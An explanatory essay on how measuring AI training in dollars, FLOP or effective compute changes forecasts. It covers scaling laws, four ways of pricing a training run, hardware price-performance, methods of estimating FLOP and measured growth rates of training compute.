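# How measuring AI training in dollars, FLOP or effective compute changes forecasts

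## What dollars, FLOP and effective compute measure

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from the scale of training, meaning how much a developer puts into producing a model. Forecasters measure that scale as the money a developer spends, the arithmetic operations its computers carry out (FLOP), or those operations adjusted for better algorithms (effective compute). All three have grown several-fold a year, money the slowest and effective compute the fastest. The choice of unit therefore changes the date a forecast gives, as well as which models fall under a law or company policy that sets a threshold for scale.

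### Training runs and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. A training run sets the parameters. Computers pass a stretch of text through the model, compare its prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers call this stage pretraining, and the model's average error at the task its pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described pretraining as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, from a very large body of data, and argued that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes out of it.

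Those other methods make up post-training. The main one is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models acquire skills such as solving science problems and writing code during this stage.

Both stages consist mainly of multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that GPT-2 (2019) took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to train, GPT-3 (2020) took 3.1 × 10^23 and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took 5 × 10^26, about 260,000 times as much as GPT-2.

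FLOP counts the operations a training run performs, while FLOP per second measures how fast the hardware performs them. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^20 FLOP per second for 58 days performs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and half as many of the same chips would take 116 days. Epoch AI found that faster chips contributed the least to the growth of training compute since 2018. Chip speed rose 1.41× a year, while the number of chips rose 1.69× and the length of runs 1.53×.

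### Why more compute has given more capable models

Developers keep paying for larger runs because the return has been unusually regular. Danny Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cited early evidence that a language model's loss follows a power law in training compute over several orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always shrinks the error by the same proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a later version in 2022, which Epoch AI built into a forecasting model the following year:

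L = E + 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Compute grows roughly with N × D, because training runs the whole model over all of the text. Making both N and D ten times larger therefore takes about a hundred times the compute. The term in N shrinks by a factor of 2.2 and the term in D by a factor of 1.9, so the removable part of the loss falls by roughly half. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase, which is why developers need compute to grow exponentially just to keep improving at a steady pace.

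How loss translates into useful ability is an empirical question. Kaplan reports that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Models' abilities have also grown roughly in parallel with training compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes skilled humans if the model can complete it half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the observation that time horizon and training compute both grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025.

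The parallel does not prove that compute alone caused the gains, since algorithms improved over the same years. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as confirmation that pretraining is still delivering gains, which seems right. But larger runs and better methods both lower loss, and the figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

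### Definitions of the three measures

Training cost is the money attributed to training a model, and there is more than one defensible way to attribute it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used three methods to price up to 45 models in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* Dollars also cover more than the other measures, as Hernandez and Brown showed with a public contest to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy as cheaply as possible. In less than a year, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the FLOP needed to reach that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold over four years. The drop in cost also reflected cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the chips' capacity.

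Training compute, in FLOP, leaves prices out. The link between the two is price-performance, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys.

Effective compute adds the quality of the method. Its starting point is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms and data cut the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) contains a small, clean example. Researchers typically trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. The paper's fitted equations predict that a model with 2.7 times as many parameters, trained for 7.7 times fewer updates, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.9×. A developer with 10^24 FLOP to spend who switched to the second recipe would do as well as someone using the first recipe with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger number is the run's effective compute.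 In general:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is measured relative to the older recipe, and the result depends on what counts as equal performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of compute limits in regulation, treats the choice of performance measure as part of any definition of effective compute and rates it as harder to measure than training compute.

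Models trained with similar FLOP can differ widely in effective compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter uses the pair to infer an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

The idea of effective compute goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown, who asked how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than it would have been to scale up 2012 methods until they matched them. Scaling up meant using more compute, parameters and data, with some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. The estimate is speculative, as they said, because the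 25-fold figure came from image recognition, while the largest runs of 2018 included game-playing systems. They thought 25 was probably too low.

### How the measures multiply

The three measures form a chain. FLOP equals dollars spent times FLOP per dollar, and effective compute equals FLOP times algorithmic efficiency. The 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI runs the chain in this order, with the terms "physical FLOP" and "effective FLOP" for the two products. It assumes $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which gives 2.4 × 10^25 physical FLOP. Because each link is a multiplication, growth rates multiply too:

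growth in FLOP = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

growth in effective compute = growth in FLOP × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, reports that training costs rise 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year. Together, these imply that training compute grows 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2× a year, close to the dashboard's separate figure of 5× for frontier language models, the largest of their time. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from spending and one quarter from better chips.

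The agreement is looser than it looks. The FLOP trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023, and the dashboard gives no starting year for costs. Epoch AI also gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% for the growth in price-performance, which alone would put the product anywhere from 4.8 to 5.8, and a range of 4× to 6× for the FLOP trend. The price-performance series uses purchase prices and manufacturers' advertised peak speeds, but developers get whatever speed their software achieves. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2× to 3× a year over the eight years to 2024, and with that range the match disappears because the formula yields only 3.0× to 4.5×. The calculation is therefore just a rough check that the dashboard's figures are consistent.

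Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain step in converting dollars to effective compute. Researchers estimate it by comparing models that reached similar performance with different amounts of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or close to 3× a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which scores capability on many tests at once, found about 6×. With FLOP growing 5× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year (5 × 3) on the lower estimate and 30× (5 × 6) on the higher.

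| Quantity | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a frontier run | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Training compute | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Effective compute, algorithms improving 3× | 15× | 3.1 months |
| Effective compute, algorithms improving 6× | 30× | 2.4 months |

If algorithms improved 6× a year, they would add more than the growth in FLOP does. Neither 15× nor 30× is very reliable as a point estimate, because the newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives ranges of 1.5× to 64× around the 3× estimate and 2× to 50× around the 6× estimate.

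### Which measure suits which question

Measuring a training run in dollars shows whether a company, university or government could pay for it. Spending on runs also has a limit, because it cannot grow much faster than the economy forever. Epoch AI's forecasting model caps a single run at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output. For the $117 trillion economy it assumes for 2023, the cap is between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion, a wide range because the limit is so uncertain.

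Matching the performance of an older training run gets less expensive over time, even as the largest runs get more expensive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) traces the falling costs to more computing per dollar and better algorithms. These gains also multiply, so at the growth rates above, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 4.5 to 9 each year. A result that cost $100 million last year would cost between $11 million and $22 million now, while the price of a frontier run has risen 3.5×.

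FLOP is the unit for working out what hardware a run needs, because a run's total FLOP equals chip speed times the number of chips times training time. Developers cannot extend the time much further. Epoch AI cites economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. To finish within nine months, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs a cluster that sustains at least 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Better algorithms improve the resulting model but do not change the cluster speed required.

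Effective compute is the best of the three measures for judging what a training run is likely to achieve. Plain FLOP can be a very poor guide, as recent models show. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Kaplan's figures as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that this count includes post-training. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so ranking the models by FLOP would have put the newer ones far behind it.

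## What training runs cost and how much computing a dollar buys

Two correct estimates of a model's training cost can differ by a factor of ten or more because they count different things. Some count only the chips' time during the final run, while others include the whole cluster, or years of experiments and salaries. The choice affects any forecast or legal threshold expressed in dollars.

### Four ways to price a model

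The simplest way to estimate the cost of a training run is to multiply the chip-hours of the final run (the number of chips times the hours they ran) by the hourly price of renting one chip from a cloud provider. This method needs little data, but it overstates the cost for companies that own their chips or negotiate private deals. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) requested quotes from providers and found that actual prices could be much lower than listed ones, so they used the rate for a three-year commitment by default.

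A company that owns its chips still has them when the run ends, but they are worth less. The amortised method charges the run for that lost value, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose about 28% of their value a year, because newer chips deliver more computing per dollar. For runs much shorter than a year, this gives approximately:

hardware cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

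There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value, before compounding. Each chip's value includes a share of the server and the network. Cottier and colleagues recommend this method for frontier models.

The purchase price covers the whole cluster, even if the developer uses it only briefly, and is the best guide to who can enter the field. Cottier and colleagues multiply a chip's price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. They leave out the building and its power supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and attributes 60% of the total cost of ownership to servers.

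Finally, an estimate can cover the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed runs, evaluation and staff pay. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for the final run by the amortised method, $90 million for the hardware used throughout development, and $800 million to buy the cluster. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development costs for the four models whose full development they studied, which would put GPT-4's total development cost at roughly $140 million to $190 million.

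### GPT-4.5 priced three ways

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, from early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The example here uses 60,000 chips for 120 days, or about 173 million chip-hours, at $2 an hour. The table also uses Epoch AI's 2024 price of $28,000 per H100, with the server and network multipliers above, and assumes the chips were new when training began.

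| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | 173 million chip-hours × $2 | about $350 million |
| Amortised hardware, before electricity | $56,500 per chip × 19,700 chip-years × 0.32 | about $360 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | 60,000 chips × $56,500 | about $3.4 billion |

The purchase price is about ten times the rental cost. Rental and amortised costs are nearly equal here, although Cottier and colleagues found that rental estimates were about twice the amortised ones on average. The match depends on the inputs. If the chips were already a year old, the amortised cost would be 28% lower, and the low and high ends of Epoch AI's ranges give rental costs of $130 million and $1.2 billion.

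OpenAI owned little computing hardware in 2024 and used Microsoft's data centres. The rental figure is therefore the closest to what OpenAI paid for the run, while Microsoft paid for the cluster.

Developers rarely disclose enough to check such estimates, but Cottier and colleagues were able to check two. BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, had a grant of €3 million, and its final run used 37% of the project's energy. Applying that share to the grant suggests the run cost about $1.2 million, between the amortised estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the cost inferred from the developers' logbook is $1.98 million, above both the rental estimate of $1.5 million and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. Two small models are thin evidence, but the results are consistent with their warning that an amortised estimate may be off by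 a factor of three or four.

### Final runs and total research spending

Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, with a median of 2.2. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added 14% to the compute of the main run, and OPT-175B's developers put their total compute at roughly twice that of the largest run.

Company accounts show a much lower share for final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development (R&D). Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. They made up 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock market filings. Total R&D compute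 therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs.

Most of the difference from Cottier and colleagues' range probably comes from what each figure includes. Their multiplier covers work on one model, while a company's budget also pays for general research, synthetic data and models it never releases. Final runs also probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

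None of the three percentages is precise. OpenAI's is based on leaked investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The documents listed $1 billion of research compute "amortized" over several years, and Epoch AI assumed that this meant $2 billion spent in 2024. If OpenAI had spent only $1 billion, the final runs' share would rise to about 12%. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models, whose training costs are very uncertain. Final runs account for a minority of the spending in every version of these estimates.

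The cost of exploration matters when comparing companies, because a company that follows the leaders can skip some of it. Its final run may cost almost as much as a leader's while its research costs far less. Denain and Wu find this pattern at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai. The widely repeated cost figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 covered only the final run, so it left out exploration.

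The split between final runs and other R&D also matters for forecasting, because spending on final runs can rise faster than the total budget. A laboratory that puts a tenth of its R&D compute into final runs could train a model several times larger by moving money from experiments. Epoch AI made a similar point when it explained why GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. It said research budgets were growing relative to the size of runs, which left room for much larger runs later.

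### How fast training costs have risen

Epoch AI's earlier report, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, argued that dollar cost indicates a developer's willingness to pay in a way that FLOP cannot. Cottier and colleagues built a more detailed cost model. They started with 276 notable AI models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, kept the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against time.

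Costs rose 2.4× a year from 2016 by the amortised method, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×, and 2.5× a year by both the rental and purchase methods. Leaving out models trained on Google's in-house chips (TPUs) changed the growth rate most, raising it to about 3×. Google did not sell TPUs, so their cost had to be estimated.

So the accounting method has little effect on how fast training costs grow but a large effect on their level. At 2.4× a year, a twofold difference in level equals about nine and a half months of growth, and the twentyfold gap between GPT-4's amortised and purchase costs equals nearly three and a half years. A forecast that training runs will "cost a billion dollars" by some date could be off by years unless it specifies the accounting method.

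More recent estimates of growth in training costs are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found a rate equivalent to 2.8× a year for the largest models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard listed 3.5× a year, without a method or an interval.

The cost of the most expensive run has risen more slowly. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that this record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4, in March 2023, and July 2026, or about 2× a year. That would take it from GPT-4's $40 million to about $400 million. Growth of 2.4× a year would have taken it to about $740 million, and 3.5× a year to about $2.6 billion.

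Part of the gap probably arises because GPT-4 was unusually expensive for its time, so growth measured from it looks slow. The database can also miss expensive runs that developers keep secret. Even so, a sixfold gap after little more than three years is large. The 2.4× estimate has the clearest method, but its data end in 2023, so 3.5× is best treated as a plausible high rate for recent years.

### Price-performance

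Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance rises 49% a year comes from sales data on 24 types of chip. For each quarter since the start of 2023, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Popular chips therefore count for more.

Price-performance grew more slowly than the average until mid-2024, at only 6% a year, while buyers were mostly choosing the H100. That chip's price-performance improved only because its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived, price-performance roughly doubled in a year. By the end of 2025, the Blackwell chip GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100.

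A growth rate of 1.49× is reasonable for a forecast over several years but unreliable for any single year. A trend fitted in mid-2024 would have shown almost no improvement in hardware, implying that nearly all future growth in FLOP had to come from spending. New chips also take time to reach data centres, and companies keep using old ones, so a new generation affects training later than it affects sales.

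A billion dollars may buy Google much more training compute than it buys a competitor that relies on Nvidia. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers more than four times. Those figures are based on what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit margin.

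### From advertised speed to real cost

To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu correct for how far real training runs fall short of a chip's advertised speed:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful arithmetic for the model. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The H800's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a dollar buys 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, close to the 4 × 10^17 in Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million. Across their full ranges of utilisation and price, the same run could cost $120 million to $560 million.

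Memory is a major reason for low utilisation. A chip can multiply numbers only as fast as memory and other chips supply them. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections to other chips, and Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it. BLOOM's developers, using an older chip, reached 48% utilisation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on a rationalist forum, points out that keeping utilisation high takes a lot of engineering. This work reduces a run's cost but not its FLOP count.

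Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the model must generate many answers, piece by piece, before it can learn from them. Utilisation during this stage is uncertain. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, the same FLOP costs five times as much as at 25%, so reinforcement learning can account for a much larger share of the money than of the FLOP.

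For work that mainly generates text, peak speed is also a poor measure of hardware progress. By an index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that accounts for memory and communication between chips, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6×. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Much of what buyers spend on chips therefore goes to memory, which FLOP does not measure.

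How much computing a dollar buys also depends on numerical precision. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster but less exact. The H800's peak speed is 53% higher at 8 bits than at 16, so a developer that can train in 8 bits without harming the model gets more FLOP for the same money. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares all chips at 32 bits, which keeps the series consistent but misses gains from shorter formats. Epoch AI multiplies operations by the number of bits, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no gain. Before combining a price-performance trend with a FLOP trend, a forecaster needs to check that both count operations at the same precision.

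### The falling price of a fixed score

The price of using a finished model has fallen while frontier training costs have risen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

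The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at an annualised rate of 75-fold, compared with 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computing.

Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found 5-fold to 10-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and found a much slower decline. Adjusted for quality, the price per token (the short pieces of text that models process) fell at most about twofold a year. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed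 task, because newer models that reason at length use many more tokens.

Zhu's result is compatible with the 13-fold figure because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers prices across the whole market. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model may save as much as Roodman and Bye estimate, but one who keeps buying the newest reasoning model may save nothing.

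These figures all measure the price of using a model, not the cost of training one. That price falls when developers build smaller models that match older ones, when software uses chips more efficiently, and when sellers accept lower margins. Dividing a training budget by 13 each year would confuse usage prices with training costs.

### Why better algorithms can raise spending

Greater efficiency may also increase companies' total spending by leading them to use more compute. Economists call this increase in use the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it outweighs the saving. If an algorithm lets a developer get the same result with a third of the compute, the developer could cut its bill by two thirds, or it could decide that larger projects are now worth paying for. Its spending rises if the amount of work it buys more than triples.

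There is good evidence that spending on AI has risen despite falling prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage as growing faster than compute costs are falling, and calls this a Jevons paradox. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

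Most of this evidence concerns the use of models, and the evidence on training is less direct. Developers have spent more and more on their largest runs even as better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given result. That fits the rebound argument, since a better algorithm makes each dollar of training more productive. But revenue, investors' enthusiasm and competition have also grown, and spending might have risen just as fast without the better algorithms. Companies do not publish the evidence needed to separate these causes, which is how a developer's budget responds to a particular efficiency gain.

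If the rebound is real, forecasters cannot treat spending and algorithmic efficiency as independent trends. For example, if a threefold efficiency gain leads a developer to spend 1.5 times as much on its next run, effective compute rises 4.5-fold. Slower algorithmic progress could likewise slow growth in spending, and a forecast that extended the two trends separately would then be too high for both.

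## How training FLOP is counted and how fast it has grown

Developers seldom publish how many FLOP a training run took, so outsiders have to estimate it, either by counting the arithmetic that the model's design requires or by working out how much arithmetic the chips performed. In *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers to count from the design when it has enough information, because a count from the hardware usually involves a guess about utilisation.

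### Counting from the model

When a language model processes a token, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two FLOP per parameter. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction did. The total is about six FLOP per parameter for each token:

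training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total as in Epoch AI's list of notable models. An error in any input causes a proportional error in the result. If Meta had kept the token count secret and an outsider had guessed 10 trillion, the estimate would have been 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

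Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those belong in the formula. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion per token, so an estimate based on all of them would be almost eleven times too high.

The formula can also overshoot for small dense models. The original Transformer, a 2017 translation model, has 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI added up the arithmetic layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 60 million parameters in tables that turn words into numbers. The computer looks these up instead of multiplying by them.

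### Counting from the hardware

A count from the hardware uses a different formula:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

OpenAI reported that it trained the largest version of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, for roughly 2,500 "V100-days", meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. Epoch AI assumed that the chips used 16-bit numbers, at which a V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and that utilisation was 30%:

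2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, the total would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, or two thirds higher. The assumed utilisation matters just as much for a modern cluster. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100 chips would perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.8 × 10^26 at 50%. At 15%, the low end of what Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining on the similar H800, they would perform only 1.2 × 10^26.

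Estimates can also change as information about a run improves. The database *Compute-intensive models* once listed 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 3, calculated from the training time of a 100,000-chip cluster. Epoch AI now lists 3.5 × 10^26.

With good records, the two methods agree fairly well. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applied both to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Counting from the design gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting from two chips running for five to six days, at an assumed 33% utilisation, gave 5.0 × 10^17. The largest gap in the published comparisons was about 40%. The estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

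### When neither method works

If a developer publishes too little about a model's design or hardware, Epoch AI sometimes infers the model's training compute from its test scores. For each benchmark, researchers plot scores against training compute for models whose compute they know, fit a curve, and find the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. They used this method for leading language models of 2024.

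This method assumes that the developer's algorithms are about as efficient as those of the models on the curve. A developer with better algorithms would reach the same score with fewer FLOP, so the estimate would be too high. Epoch AI tells researchers not to use these totals to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the totals were calculated by assuming a relationship between the two.

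Epoch AI grades its entries by how far off they might be. It is 90% confident that a "confident" entry is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" entry within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" entry within a factor of 31. It grades GPT-4 as speculative because it relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Taken literally, that grade means the estimated total of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP could be anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The uncertainty about compute may be smaller, because the grade reflects whichever is least certain of compute, parameters and the amount of data.

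### What a total leaves out

Careful estimators can still disagree about which compute to count. Epoch AI includes the compute of any pretrained model that a developer builds on. Its total for Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct is therefore 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as for Meta's Llama 3-70B, although Meta probably did nearly all of the computing.

Most FLOP counts for a distilled model include only the small model's own training, as Epoch AI pointed out in a 2025 essay with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. A full count would add the large model's training and the work of running it to produce outputs for the small one. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI lists 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth and 2.2 × 10^24 for the mid-sized Maverick, about 24 times less. The smaller number is a fair guide to the compute Maverick took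 for a company that already had Behemoth, but a company starting from nothing would need to count both.

Some developers also use one model to write training text for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this synthetic data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, which the essay describes as an extreme case. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its totals. Compute for reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, is often left out too, even though a developer may generate millions of answers to train one.

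Epoch AI counts a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pretraining, although the two can have very different effects. The essay's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o with additional training that took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 spends longer on each question. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model, and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%.

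The essay estimated that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with 4× to 5× a year for pretraining. Starting from a tenth of pretraining compute, it would catch up within four to seven months, so growth that fast could only be temporary. But it means that a count of pretraining compute alone, which came close to the full total in 2023, could be far too low for a recent model.

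For game-playing systems, training FLOP estimates can depend heavily on whether simulated games are counted. DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, and most of its compute went into simulating games. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's current list gives 6.5 × 10^20 and 3.4 × 10^20, at least 150 times less. Leaving out the simulated games could produce a gap that large, though Epoch AI may have had other reasons for the change.

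### One FLOP at 8 bits and at 16 bits

OpenAI's 2018 count and Epoch AI's database both treat an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. Most older chips run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Nvidia's Rubin runs 4.4 times as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post. A Rubin cluster that could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month at 16 bits could therefore perform 4.4 × 10^26 at 8 bits.

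Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 8 bits, using roughly 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, Nesov revised the estimate to 16-bit training on 25,000 H100s. The FLOP estimate fell by a factor of three or more, but the hardware estimate only halved. An outsider who knows a cluster's size but not the number format can easily misjudge the FLOP by a factor of two.

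### The measured growth of training compute

OpenAI's 2018 analysis made training compute a standard measure of AI progress. OpenAI estimated the compute behind 15 well-known results and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11× a year. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, whereas doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold rise. OpenAI later extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, and others soon asked how long such fast growth could last.

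The growth in training compute seemed to stop almost at once. By one count, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the trend using 123 systems instead of the earlier 15. It found that compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. In a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, compute doubled more slowly, every ten months.

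Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as many estimates, and its dashboard now has a figure for language models alone.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 prominent results (OpenAI) | 2012–2017 | 11× | 3.4 months |
| Regular-scale models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Large-scale models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
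| All notable models (Epoch AI) | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at any time (Epoch AI) | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, after the 2018 slowdown (Epoch AI) | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
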